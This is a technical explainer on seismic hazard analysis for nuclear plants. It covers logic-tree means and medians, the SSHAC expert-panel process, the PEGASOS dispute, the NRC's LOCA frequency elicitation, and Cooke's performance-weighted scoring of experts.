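As the shaking gets stronger, the optimistic branch's frequency falls so fast that it hardly contributes to the mean. The mean is always at least 0.2 times the pessimistic branch's frequency, and at 2 g it is only slightly above that. At low frequencies the mean therefore depends mainly on how much weight the experts gave to the pessimistic branch.

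Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, compared 30 studies, all but one for nuclear sites. They note that the mean hazard curve is often close to the median at short return periods and climbs to around the 84th percentile at long ones. The disagreement about shaking was about as wide at a return period of 100,000 years as at 475, so the mean probably climbs because hazard curves get steeper, which turns the same disagreement about shaking into a larger disagreement about frequency. If the estimates of shaking follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm, a typical figure for these studies, the mean frequency is at about the 65th percentile when frequency falls as the 1.5th power of acceleration, and at about the 81st when it falls as the 3.5th power. The slopes in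 the 30 studies were mostly between these two values.

The gap between the mean and median curves looks smaller when measured in acceleration. In the example, the acceleration exceeded with a frequency of one in 100,000 a year is 1.06 g on the mean curve and 0.90 g on the median, a ratio of about 1.2. In most of the 30 studies the ratio was between 1.0 and 1.5, with many near 1.2.

Regulators disagree about which curve to use. US nuclear studies use the mean. According to VTT, a Finnish research centre, Finland's 2019 rules set the design-basis earthquake from the median curve at a frequency of one in 100,000 a year. In the example, the possibility of a magnitude 7 earthquake has no effect on the median, and would still have none if the experts raised its weight from 20% to 49%. It does affect the mean, and a PSA needs the mean because the average accident frequency depends on the average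 hazard.

But the mean is also sensitive to extreme opinions. In 1992 the engineer Allin Cornell compared hazard studies of US plants by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with those by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body. According to Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, the medians for a given site were broadly similar, but Livermore's means were much higher because its range of opinion was wider. Cornell's findings led to the SSHAC guidelines on how expert panels should set the weights.

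### From shaking to core damage

A hazard curve gives the frequency of shaking, and a fragility curve gives the chance of failure at each level of it. Engineers estimate fragility curves for individual pumps, tanks and walls, and a full seismic PSA combines them through the plant's event trees and fault trees. A simpler calculation uses a single curve for the whole plant:

core damage frequency = ∫ P(core damage | a) × |dλ/da| da

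Here |dλ/da| is the size of the hazard curve's slope at acceleration a. Multiplying it by the width of a narrow band of accelerations gives the yearly frequency of shaking within that band. Four wide bands are enough for an illustration, which uses the mean curve from the example and invented probabilities of core damage.

| Peak acceleration | Frequency, per year | Chance of core damage | Core damage per million years |
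|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 g | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.01% | 0.3 |
| 0.5–1 g | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1–2 g | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 30% | 3.9 |
| Above 2 g | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 90% | 0.3 |

The total is 7.0 per million years, or once in about 140,000 years. Shaking above 2 g would almost certainly damage the core, but it is so rare that it adds only 4%. Most of the risk comes from shaking between 1 and 2 g, which is more likely and often severe enough to cause damage. The pessimistic branch has a fifth of the weight but accounts for more than half of the total. Using the median curve would give 3.9 per million years.

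### What US nuclear studies use now

US studies take their earthquake sources and their ground-motion model from separate projects. For the sources, they use *Central and Eastern United States Seismic Source Characterization for Nuclear Facilities*, a model published in 2012 by the US Department of Energy (DOE), EPRI and the NRC. It replaced EPRI's and Livermore's models from the 1980s and covers the central and eastern United States, which contain every operating plant except Columbia, Diablo Canyon and Palo Verde. It uses earthquake and geological data from 1568 through 2008, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Seismic models allow U.S. nuclear facilities to reassess seismic risk* (2012).

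The model uses a logic tree to weight several possible maximum magnitudes for each zone. EPRI's *Central and Eastern United States Seismic Source Characterization for Nuclear Facilities* (2015), a correction to the 2012 report of the same name, lists the values. In the 2012 model, the experts' values for the midcontinent were 5.6 (weight 0.101), 6.1 (0.244), 6.6 (0.310), 7.2 (0.244) and 8.0 (0.101). The correction changed 8.0 to 7.9 and altered some values in other zones by up to 0.3. EPRI recalculated the hazard at two sites in or near the most affected zones, found a negligible difference and left the model as it was.

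To estimate shaking, the NRC now uses NGA-East, a set of ground-motion formulas and weights for central and eastern North America, published in 2018. Stable regions such as this have few recordings of strong earthquakes, and Gulerce notes that models for them therefore rely on simulations. The NRC's *Seismic Hazard Report Background*, a template for its reports on individual plants, describes how the staff combine NGA-East with the model of earthquake sources. They include zones of scattered earthquakes within 500 km of the plant and sources of repeated large earthquakes within 1,000 km. They use NGA-East to calculate the shaking on hard rock, then adjust it for the soil and rock under the plant using another logic tree, which has more than 200 end branches.

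The NRC's *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment* explains how staff then check whether the new hazard matters for safety. They compare the new shaking estimate with the plant's design basis and with the estimate made after the Fukushima accident. If the new estimate exceeds the design basis and is more than 10% above the earlier estimate, they combine the hazard curves with an estimate of the plant's capacity to withstand shaking. They do this at four vibration frequencies, because different structures and equipment respond to different ones. If the average increase in core damage frequency is less than one in 100,000 a year, they end the review. Otherwise, they do further analysis. By September 2025, the NRC had listed 13 completed site reports.

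### The argument over an update

In 2012, the sponsors expected the source model to need no significant revision "for a number of years". They had tried to include the full range of defensible interpretations, so that new findings would usually fall within it. The project's website, EPRI's *CEUS-SSC*, lists only minor corrections since then.

Arcos and Coppersmith (2026), in *Should the CEUS SSC Model Be Updated?*, argue that the 2012 model is due for a comprehensive update. Coppersmith led the technical work on that model. Its earthquake catalogue stops before the 2011 earthquake at Mineral, Virginia, the 2020 earthquake at Sparta, North Carolina, and a large increase in earthquakes caused by human activity. Geologists have also investigated more prehistoric earthquakes since then, and the US Geological Survey's separate national hazard model includes sources that the 2012 model lacks. Studies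 of individual plants have made local adjustments, but nobody has systematically revised the whole model. Companies are now looking for sites for new reactors.

A test presented on the same day in April 2026 found that updating one of the inputs, the maximum magnitude assumed for each zone, had little effect. *Updated Mmax Distributions for Seismic Hazard Analyses of Nuclear Facilities* (Chandrasekhar, Montaldo Falero and Youngs, 2026) added the earthquakes since 2008 and recalculated the maximum magnitudes. Many of them shifted slightly downwards, and the hazard at low frequencies generally fell a little at three demonstration sites. The statistics would produce a downward shift if none of the new earthquakes were near the assumed maximum, since each smaller earthquake is weak evidence against a very high maximum. However, many of the added earthquakes were in Texas and Oklahoma, where human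 activity probably caused them, so they may be a poor guide to natural earthquakes elsewhere.

The two positions are compatible, and Montaldo Falero and Youngs co-wrote both papers. The test kept the 2012 earthquake rates, so it could not show how new rates or newly identified sources would change the hazard. The Geological Survey has continued to revise its own model. *Mean Seismic Hazard Curves and Uniform-Hazard Ground Motion Values* (Altekruse, Powers and Milner, 2026), released in August 2026, provides new hazard curves with corrected rates for a few central and eastern faults and a different treatment of uncertainty where the eastern and western ground-motion models meet.

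An update could also narrow the uncertainty. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas found that when a site had been studied more than once, the later study usually had a narrower range. But at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, the range widened, probably because the later study examined the uncertainties more thoroughly.

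## Running an expert panel

The weights in a logic tree come from experts, and the way a study collects their judgments can change the result. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EPRI each asked experts to assess the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Both groups were competent and had much the same data, but Livermore's mean hazard estimates were much higher because its experts held a wider range of opinions.

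Suppose two panels both give a median of one in 100,000 a year for the same level of ground shaking, and both describe their uncertainty with a lognormal distribution. The first panel is 90% sure that the true frequency lies within a factor of 5 of the median, which makes its mean about 1.6 in 100,000. The second allows a factor of 27, which makes its mean about 7.4 in 100,000. A regulator who uses means would put the hazard more than four times higher for the second panel.

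The NRC, the DOE and EPRI asked the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find a better procedure. Its members included Cornell, who had compared the two studies. After four years, the committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that hazard studies differed because of their procedures rather than their science. One questionable procedure was asking experts to weight their own answers to each question, as Livermore had done. Klügel (2005) objects in *Expert Judgement Methods* that this gives experts no reason to rate themselves honestly.

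The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the committee's report. The review's *Summary and Conclusions* agrees that choosing experts carefully and handling their discussions skilfully can improve a study. But the reviewers had asked the committee to show how it drew its lessons from past studies, and the final report cited only Livermore's and EPRI's, so there was little published evidence that procedure was to blame. The reviewers also found some of the recommended statistical methods more sophisticated than the data justified, and thought that combining opinions by judgment might work at least as well as using a formula.

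### What the panel is trying to produce

The current rules, in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213, 2018), call for the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs from the lowest to the highest value that someone could defend on the evidence.

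Suppose eight of ten seismologists use one model of a fault and two use another. A poll would give the second model a weight of 20%, but a SSHAC team might give it 50% if it fits the data as well as the first, or drop it if it relies on a misdated earthquake. The team can also add a model that nobody has published, because published models may not cover all the reasonable possibilities. The team has to agree on a distribution that represents the uncertainty, but not on which model is right.

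The NRC tells teams not to give a small weight to a model they consider indefensible just to include everyone's ideas. Even with a small weight, such a model can dominate the mean hazard at low frequencies, as the pessimistic branch did in the earlier logic tree.

In November 2024, the NRC published *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255), which gives general advice for subjects without their own rules. It describes the target as the range of the technical community's views. The National Research Council's reviewers had doubted that experts could judge what their whole community thinks. The 2018 wording partly avoids this difficulty, because a team can defend an interpretation from the evidence without knowing how many colleagues accept it.

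### A Level 3 study from start to finish

SSHAC studies come in four levels, and Level 3 is now the usual choice for nuclear plants. The sponsor, typically the plant's owner, pays for the study but must stay out of the technical decisions. Two technical integration teams, usually with at least five members each, build the models of earthquake sources and ground motion. Resource experts explain data to the teams impartially, and proponent experts argue for particular models. Team members who want to promote their own model must announce that they are acting as proponents, then return to being impartial. Some have advised against their own models. A team's leader can remove a member who remains partisan.

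The teams first evaluate what is known. They compile a shared database, including studies they may later reject, and can commission fieldwork on questions that strongly affect the hazard. New data sometimes show that earlier uncertainty ranges were too narrow. At the first workshop, the hazard analyst presents calculations showing which questions matter most, and resource experts describe the data that could answer them. At the second, proponents of competing models debate each other and take questions from the team. If a proponent cannot come, the team's leader should present that person's view.

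The teams then build their models, mostly in closed meetings between workshops, where they choose the branches of the logic tree and assign the weights. Keeping this phase separate from the first lets each team consider every model before committing to one. This separation also distinguishes the SSHAC process from classical elicitation, which assumes that experts already know enough to answer and need only good questions.

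Once the teams have preliminary models, the analyst calculates the hazard and shows how much each branch affects it. If two models of a fault give nearly the same hazard curve, there is little point in arguing about their weights. If uncertainty about one ground-motion input causes half the spread in the results, that input deserves more work. The teams discuss these findings at the third workshop and then finish their models. They send the analyst a hazard input document that lists every branch and weight without the reasons, so that the analyst has nothing to interpret. The reasons go into the main report, which must be detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the calculation and must give the reason for excluding each rejected model.

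A peer review panel, ideally of five people, follows the study throughout. Its members mostly observe the first two workshops, but at the third they question the teams directly. The NRC requires this "participatory" review because reviewers who see only a finished report may find a mistake that forces the teams to redo almost all their work. The panel judges whether the teams have justified their choices, even if its members would have chosen differently. At the end, it tells the sponsor by letter whether the study followed the process and captured the range of defensible interpretations.

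No quantitative test can show that a team has captured that range, so the letter has to serve as confirmation. The reviewers need to be independent, but the field is small and they often know the people they are reviewing. The guidelines allow this and call for open disclosure of possible conflicts of interest.

### The other levels

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Peer reviewers |
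|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | Little or none | About two |
| 2 | A small team | Individual conversations | Two or more |
| 3 | Teams of five or more | Workshops | Four to seven |
| 4 | Five to ten experts, or four to six small teams, for each subject | Workshops | Four to seven |

All four levels have the same goal and require continuous peer review. A Level 1 team relies mainly on published work. At Level 2, the team also contacts resource experts and proponents by telephone or email or in person, and gets their written agreement that its notes are accurate. The team must also calculate a preliminary hazard and use the results to improve the model. The biggest increase in cost and effort comes between Levels 2 and 3. According to the NRC, most ordinary hazard studies would not qualify even for Level 1.

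In a Level 4 study, each expert or small team builds a separate logic tree. A technical facilitator questions them one at a time and then combines the trees, usually with equal weights. Separate interviews should make it harder for one forceful colleague to dominate, but the process takes more time and produces much larger trees. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reliable for regulation, and every US nuclear power plant now has a Level 3 study.

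At the NRC's request, the US Geological Survey collected lessons from the first decade of these studies. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009), based on three workshops attended by about 40 specialists, recommends that the sponsor and the regulator discuss the study's level before work begins. A study that follows every rule may still fail to win the regulator's approval.

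### Asking the questions and countering bias

NRC staff consulted for the 2024 guidance said that experts on past panels had often understood the same question differently. If a facilitator asks how likely a valve is to leak, one expert may think of a drip and another of 100 gallons a minute. One may give a probability per year and the other a probability each time the valve closes. A better question specifies the type of valve, the pressure, the size of the leak and the number of attempts. The NRC therefore has the experts help refine the questions, then receive training and try out the procedure before giving their estimates.

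The NRC tested a draft of this guidance in three projects:

- The first concerned electrical circuits damaged by fire. A panel of electrical engineers identified the important effects, and a second panel of risk analysts estimated probabilities.
- The second concerned accidents in which high-pressure reactor water enters a connected low-pressure system. The experts met online to save money and had to estimate probabilities below one in 100,000.
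- The third concerned the probability of human error.

These projects showed that a panel could carry out the procedure, and they helped the NRC improve it. Nobody could check whether the estimates were accurate, because the true values were unknown.

Experts' answers can be biased even when the question is clear. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, and experts who anchor on a number adjust too little when they learn something new. People also tend to prefer models they know well or have read about recently, and to overestimate the probability of an event that makes a good story. An expert may also make unstated assumptions and so estimate the chance of an event only under particular conditions.

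The NRC guidelines say that the best remedy is to tell experts about these biases, though they describe their account of the psychology as simplified. They also recommend that the leader ask experts to state their assumptions, explain why they prefer a model and consider values outside their first range. Early in the study, they recommend that the analyst hide the actual level of shaking by dividing every result by a reference value. The team might then learn that one choice raises the shaking by 30%, but not whether it rises from 0.2 g to 0.26 g or from 0.5 g to 0.65 g.

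Hiding the hazard values from the experts is especially useful if the sponsor has already chosen a reactor designed for a fixed level of earthquake shaking. Experts who know that level may favour models that keep the hazard below it. The guidelines also advise teams not to write a detailed defence of their preliminary models, because people are reluctant to abandon something they have worked hard to justify. The experts do see the hazard values at the third workshop, while they can still change their models, so some risk of anchoring remains.

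To reduce group pressure, the NRC asks experts to disclose conflicts of interest and to speak for themselves rather than their employers. The experts discuss the evidence together but keep their own judgments, and they don't have to reach a consensus. The NRC's guidance is less developed on group pressure than on individual biases, and it lists social biases as a subject for future work.

### The dispute over PEGASOS

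PEGASOS, completed in 2004, used Level 4, the most elaborate version of the process, to study the earthquake hazard at Switzerland's four nuclear power plant sites. It gave higher estimates than earlier Swiss studies. The experts' separate logic trees combined into one with 10²⁶ possible paths, so many that a computer calculating a billion hazard curves a second would need about three billion years to work through them.

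A tree of that size may not represent the uncertainty well. Many of its branches may lead to similar levels of shaking, and it is hard to see how the weights affect the final distribution. The NRC discourages analysts from deleting or merging branches on their own, because the experts might no longer recognise the model as theirs. Several later studies instead scaled a single "backbone" ground-motion model up and down to cover the range the experts considered defensible.

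Klügel, who worked for Gösgen, one of the four plants, argued that PEGASOS had failed to produce results usable for decisions. His employer had a financial interest in a lower hazard estimate, but his arguments deserve an answer on their merits. He complained that the study's choice of reference ground conditions made its results hard to compare with other Swiss and American work. He also objected that the SSHAC process did not require a specialist in probability to help experts express their beliefs consistently.

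He mainly objected that the process lacked empirical control. He thought that experts' probabilities should be open to comparison with observations, and that agreement among many people does not make a belief true. A peer review letter cannot answer this objection, because it confirms that the experts followed a sound procedure and gave good reasons, not that their estimates are accurate. However, estimates can hardly be tested directly for shaking expected at most once in 10,000 years.

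Klügel also showed a very flat probability distribution for large radioactive releases caused by earthquakes at Gösgen, and said that such a result made decisions almost impossible. This is weaker evidence against expert panels, because the spread in his example came only from scatter in ground-motion data and did not include the disagreements between models that a panel would add. A wide distribution can also be correct when little is known, even if it makes decisions hard.

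In a 2005 reply in *Engineering Geology*, Roger Musson and other PEGASOS participants argued that Klügel had misunderstood the role of uncertainty. They also argued that the calculations he had published as tests of PEGASOS were themselves hazard estimates, made with different and often questionable assumptions. If so, a mismatch with PEGASOS could not show which estimate was wrong. Their reply answers his particular tests but does not provide the empirical control he demanded.

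The plants' operators then paid for a follow-up, the PEGASOS Refinement Project, which ran from 2008 to 2013 and used new measurements of the ground beneath the plants. The Swiss regulator accepted much of it but replaced the project's model of earthquake sources with one from the Swiss Seismological Service.

### Deciding when a study is out of date

A hazard study describes what experts knew when they made it. The DOE requires a review of its own sites' studies at least every ten years, and a new fault or a surprising earthquake can prompt one sooner. The NRC recommends starting with a Level 1 study that uses the latest information, then comparing it with the old study in six respects:

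- the available data, models and methods
- the inputs to the hazard calculation
- the mean hazard
- the technical reasons behind the inputs
- the new hazard compared with the plant's design basis
- the calculated risk compared with safety targets.

If much of the old model is no longer defensible, the owner should replace it with a new Level 3 or 4 study. If only a few parts have changed, a Level 2 or 3 study can revise them. A study at either of those levels can also add local detail to a regional model that is otherwise sound. There is no numerical threshold for a significant change, so deciding whether a change is significant requires expert judgment.

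The fourth comparison matters for the dispute over the 2012 model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States. Updating the model's maximum magnitudes has little effect on the calculated hazard, but under the NRC's criteria this is not enough to show that the model is still adequate, because the scientific case for its inputs may have changed.

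## Combining the experts' judgments

Suppose three experts estimate the frequency of the same pipe break at 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ a year. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is 10⁻⁵. The choice of mean alone changes the combined estimate by a factor of 34.

The highest estimate accounts for 99% of the arithmetic mean. If the third expert lowered their estimate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the arithmetic mean would barely change, while the geometric mean would fall to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶.

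Probability theory favours the arithmetic mean because a PSA needs the expected frequency. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected frequency is the arithmetic mean of their estimates, as in a logic tree with three equally weighted branches. The geometric mean is a better guide to the middle of the group. WASH-1400 used it to get the one-in-a-billion figure for the control rods, which Lewis and colleagues found arbitrary.

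### How the LOCA panel worked

The LOCA priors came from the NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), an expert study that required a choice between these rules. US regulations require emergency cooling to cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. The NRC was considering a smaller break as the design basis and wanted to know how the frequency of breaks depends on their size.

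The staff tested the procedure on their own colleagues, then listed 55 qualified people, approached 25 and chose 12. All 12 had at least 25 years of relevant experience. They came from reactor vendors, plant owners, consultancies, laboratories and European regulators.

The experts' training began with questions outside their field, such as how many American men were 65 or over in 2000 and how many of them had arthritis or cataracts. For each question, they gave a median, a 5th percentile and a 95th percentile. The true answer should fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles 90% of the time, but it did so in 206 of 299 cases (69%), counting the answers of some facilitators who took part.

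The panelists estimated the frequency of a large break indirectly, by comparison with "base cases", well-defined conditions that could cause a LOCA. A few of them first calculated the base-case frequencies, using either operating experience or fracture models. Each panelist then picked out the pipes and other components that mattered most and estimated how much more or less likely each was to fail than a base case. To take an invented figure, if a base case has a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year and a panelist thinks another set of pipes is four times as likely to break, those pipes contribute 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Adding up the contributions gives that panelist's total. The panelists gave a 5th and a 95th percentile and a written reason for every ratio, and the facilitators went through the answers with each panelist alone in a day-long interview. The panelists could revise their answers after seeing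 the group's preliminary results.

The study covered only failures that ageing could make worse in normal operation, and left out earthquakes and stuck valves. The panelists largely agreed on the engineering. Nearly all saw welds as the likely weak points, and most thought that a small pipe is more likely to break completely than a large pipe is to open a hole of the same size.

For the smallest breaks at pressurized-water reactors, the panelists' highest median was eight times the lowest. For the largest breaks, the highest and lowest medians differed by about seven orders of magnitude. One panelist's 95th percentile was below every other panelist's 5th.

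To correct for overconfidence, the NRC widened the narrower ranges. It calculated the ratio of each panelist's 95th percentile to the median, took the geometric mean of these ratios across the panel, and raised any smaller ratio to that value. It did the same below the median. For the largest breaks at pressurized-water reactors, the geometric mean was 33, so a panelist's ratio of 10 would be raised to 33. The adjustment at most roughly doubled the group's mean. The NRC also tried treating every 90% range as a 50% range. That pushed six of nine panelists' means for three-inch breaks at pressurized-water reactors above one in 1,000 a year, much higher than operating experience suggests, and the NRC dropped the idea.

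### One panel, several answers

The table gives the group's mean frequencies per year, after the overconfidence adjustment, under both averaging rules.

| Leak larger than (gallons a minute) | Pressurized-water, geometric | Pressurized-water, arithmetic | Boiling-water, geometric | Boiling-water, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,500 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
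| 5,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 25,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 500,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

A leak of 25,000 gallons a minute requires a hole about seven inches across, and a leak of 500,000 requires one of 31 inches or more. The top row for pressurized-water reactors includes ruptured steam-generator tubes, which have happened, and the choice of rule for combining the judgments hardly affects the estimate in that row. For the largest breaks at the same reactors, the choice changes the estimate by a factor of about 50.

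The largest gap for boiling-water reactors, a factor of 36 at seven inches, is mostly due to one panelist. Unlike the others, this panelist thought stress corrosion cracking in the large recirculation pipes was nearly as likely to cause a seven-inch break as a half-inch one. The operating record cannot rule out the high figure of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. No such break occurred in the 574 reactor-years from 2003 to 2020, but at that rate the chance of seeing none was 86%.

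The NRC presented the geometric means as its summary because extreme opinions did not dominate them and they were close to the panel's median. Brothers (2005), an outside reviewer, supported this choice in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, arguing that an outlier is one opinion and should not determine the result. Brothers added that the case for the arithmetic mean assumes equally relevant expertise, which this panel may not have had. But the geometric mean also gives every panelist the same weight, so unequal expertise is a reason to weight panelists differently with either mean.

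Brothers also thought that no rule suits every case, and used weather forecasting to show why. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% based on past experience, and ten forecasters each say 55%. If each has separate evidence, their agreement should raise the probability to nearly 90%, which neither kind of mean can produce. But if they all looked at the same satellite picture, the probability should be 55%. LOCA experts have mostly studied the same cracks and leaks, so they are more like the forecasters who share a picture.

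The NRC's rule can also leave disagreement between experts out of the uncertainty range. For each percentile, such as the 5th or 95th, it takes the geometric mean of the panelists' estimates. If one expert's range is 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ and another's is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, the combined range is 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probability distributions instead keeps both possibilities. For the largest breaks at pressurized-water reactors, the NRC's combined range runs from 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ a year, while averaging the distributions gives 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC reported the panel's disagreement separately, as confidence bounds, but a user who copies only the summary range will miss it.

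The NRC declined to recommend one set of figures for all purposes and left users to judge which was appropriate. For breaks of more than seven inches at pressurized-water reactors, Eide and colleagues had to work from the range based on the geometric mean. Switching to the arithmetic mean would have raised the seven-inch figure nearly sixfold. Accounting for 18 years without a LOCA changed the large-LOCA mean far less.

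### Weighting experts by test questions

Both rules treat the experts as equally good. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing them instead. In his "classical model", experts answer the study's questions plus about ten test questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Their scores on the test questions determine their weights.

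Meng (2005), in *Performance Based Experts Aggregation*, sets out the formulas. An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals, which should contain the truth with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s be the fractions of the N true answers that actually fall in each interval. The mismatch between them is

I(s; p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

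and the statistical accuracy score is

accuracy = 1 − F(2N × I(s; p))

where F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were correct would do at least this badly by chance. A perfect match scores 1.

An expert could do well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. For each question the analyst takes a scale that covers all the experts' answers and the truth, with a small margin, and works out the fraction rᵢ of the scale that each of the expert's intervals occupies. Then

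information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

averaged over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, percentiles of 35, 50 and 65 score 0.79, and percentiles of 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their accuracy and information scores, or zero if their accuracy score is below a cutoff. The analyst tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the same test questions.

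The example below uses an invented panel and ten test questions. The experts' average information scores are the three given above, and the cutoff is 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 49% |
| Middling | 0, 3, 5, 2 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 51% |
| Overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0 |

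The middling expert makes up for lower accuracy with narrower ranges. The overconfident expert's ranges missed six of the ten true answers when they should have missed only one. Narrow ranges cannot make up for that, because accuracy scores vary by factors of hundreds or more, while information scores, which reward narrow ranges, vary by factors of less than ten.

Suppose these three experts gave the pipe-break frequencies at the start of this section: the cautious expert estimated 10⁻⁵, the middling one 10⁻⁷ and the overconfident one 10⁻³. The weighted arithmetic mean is 5 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 70 times lower than the equal-weight mean. If the overconfident expert had given the lowest estimate instead, the weighted mean could have been higher than the equal-weight one.

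### Does performance weighting work?

Most of the evidence comes from Cooke and close colleagues, though they have published their data. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. They scored each combined distribution by the product of accuracy and information. Performance weights scored higher in all but one study. However, this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which gives performance weights an unfair advantage.

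Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had raised this problem in 2008. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and checked the prediction for the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach in two larger analyses. One, of 28 studies, found a significant advantage for performance weights, and the other, of 40, found no significant advantage.

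Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. For example, a coin might land heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, and each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave to the observed results. With all the tosses included, the weights are equal and the combined forecast is a correct 0.5. Removing one tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the other's weight, so the forecast for the missing tail drops to 0.32. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for that head to 0.32. The example shows that the bias exists, but not how much of Clemen's result it explains.

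Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. Their average advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 on the questions used to set them to 1.4 on new questions. In one study, they did better than equal weights on the questions used to set them but worse on new ones, however many questions were used.

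The gain came from narrower distributions. On new questions, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones but only about three-quarters as accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the comparison to 49 studies in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020) and found the same pattern. Performance weights did better in 42 of them, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Someone whose probabilities were exactly right would average 0.5, so the loss is modest. But the product score lets a narrower range make up for lower accuracy, and a regulator who mainly fears underestimating a hazard may not want that trade-off.

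About three-quarters of the 530 individual experts in the larger set did badly, with accuracy scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. The questions came from their own fields, which weakens a suggestion by Brothers that the LOCA panelists might be well calibrated on pipes even though they were overconfident about census data.

Cooke and colleagues then tested whether good and bad scores were just luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times, creating panels in which no expert was consistently better than another. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average accuracy would beat 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

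Differences in skill are therefore real, but ten or fifteen questions measure them only roughly. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts got all the weight when scored on some sets of 13 of those questions and none when scored on others. The tests support the method on average, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular panel's weights are right.

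Colson and Cooke report that, in the same data, averaging the experts' percentiles gave distributions that failed the accuracy test in 18 of the 33 studies. The NRC's LOCA summary averages percentiles on a logarithmic scale, so its ranges are probably too narrow as well.

### Scoring people or weighing arguments

The SSHAC process does not score experts on test questions. Depending on the level of the study, either a team weights the models by the evidence or a facilitator weights the experts, usually equally. One argument for not using test scores is that experts' reasons bear directly on the question. A model that rests on a mistake should lose influence however well its author does on a test, and colleagues can find a mistake that doesn't show up in a test score. Equal weights also spare the facilitator from telling half the panel that their opinions will get no weight. Testing experts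 also takes work, and Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

Equal weights treat experts as interchangeable, which the shuffling test contradicts for most panels. Weights assigned by the team avoid that objection but are open to Klügel's, since no observation shows that they are accurate. A badly calibrated expert may also make a good argument but give a range that is far too narrow, and discussing the evidence may not reveal this.

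Meng examined whether the PEGASOS experts could be scored retrospectively and concluded that using real measurements would require interviewing them again. The study instead used simulated observations from a separate computer model of Swiss earthquakes. PEGASOS had four groups for earthquake sources, five experts for ground motion and four for the effects of local soil, which makes 80 combinations. Meng scored five of these on 15 simulated values. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.0002 to 0.25, and one combination received 54% of the weight. The performance-weighted result scored 0.50 for accuracy, compared with 0.19 for equal weights.

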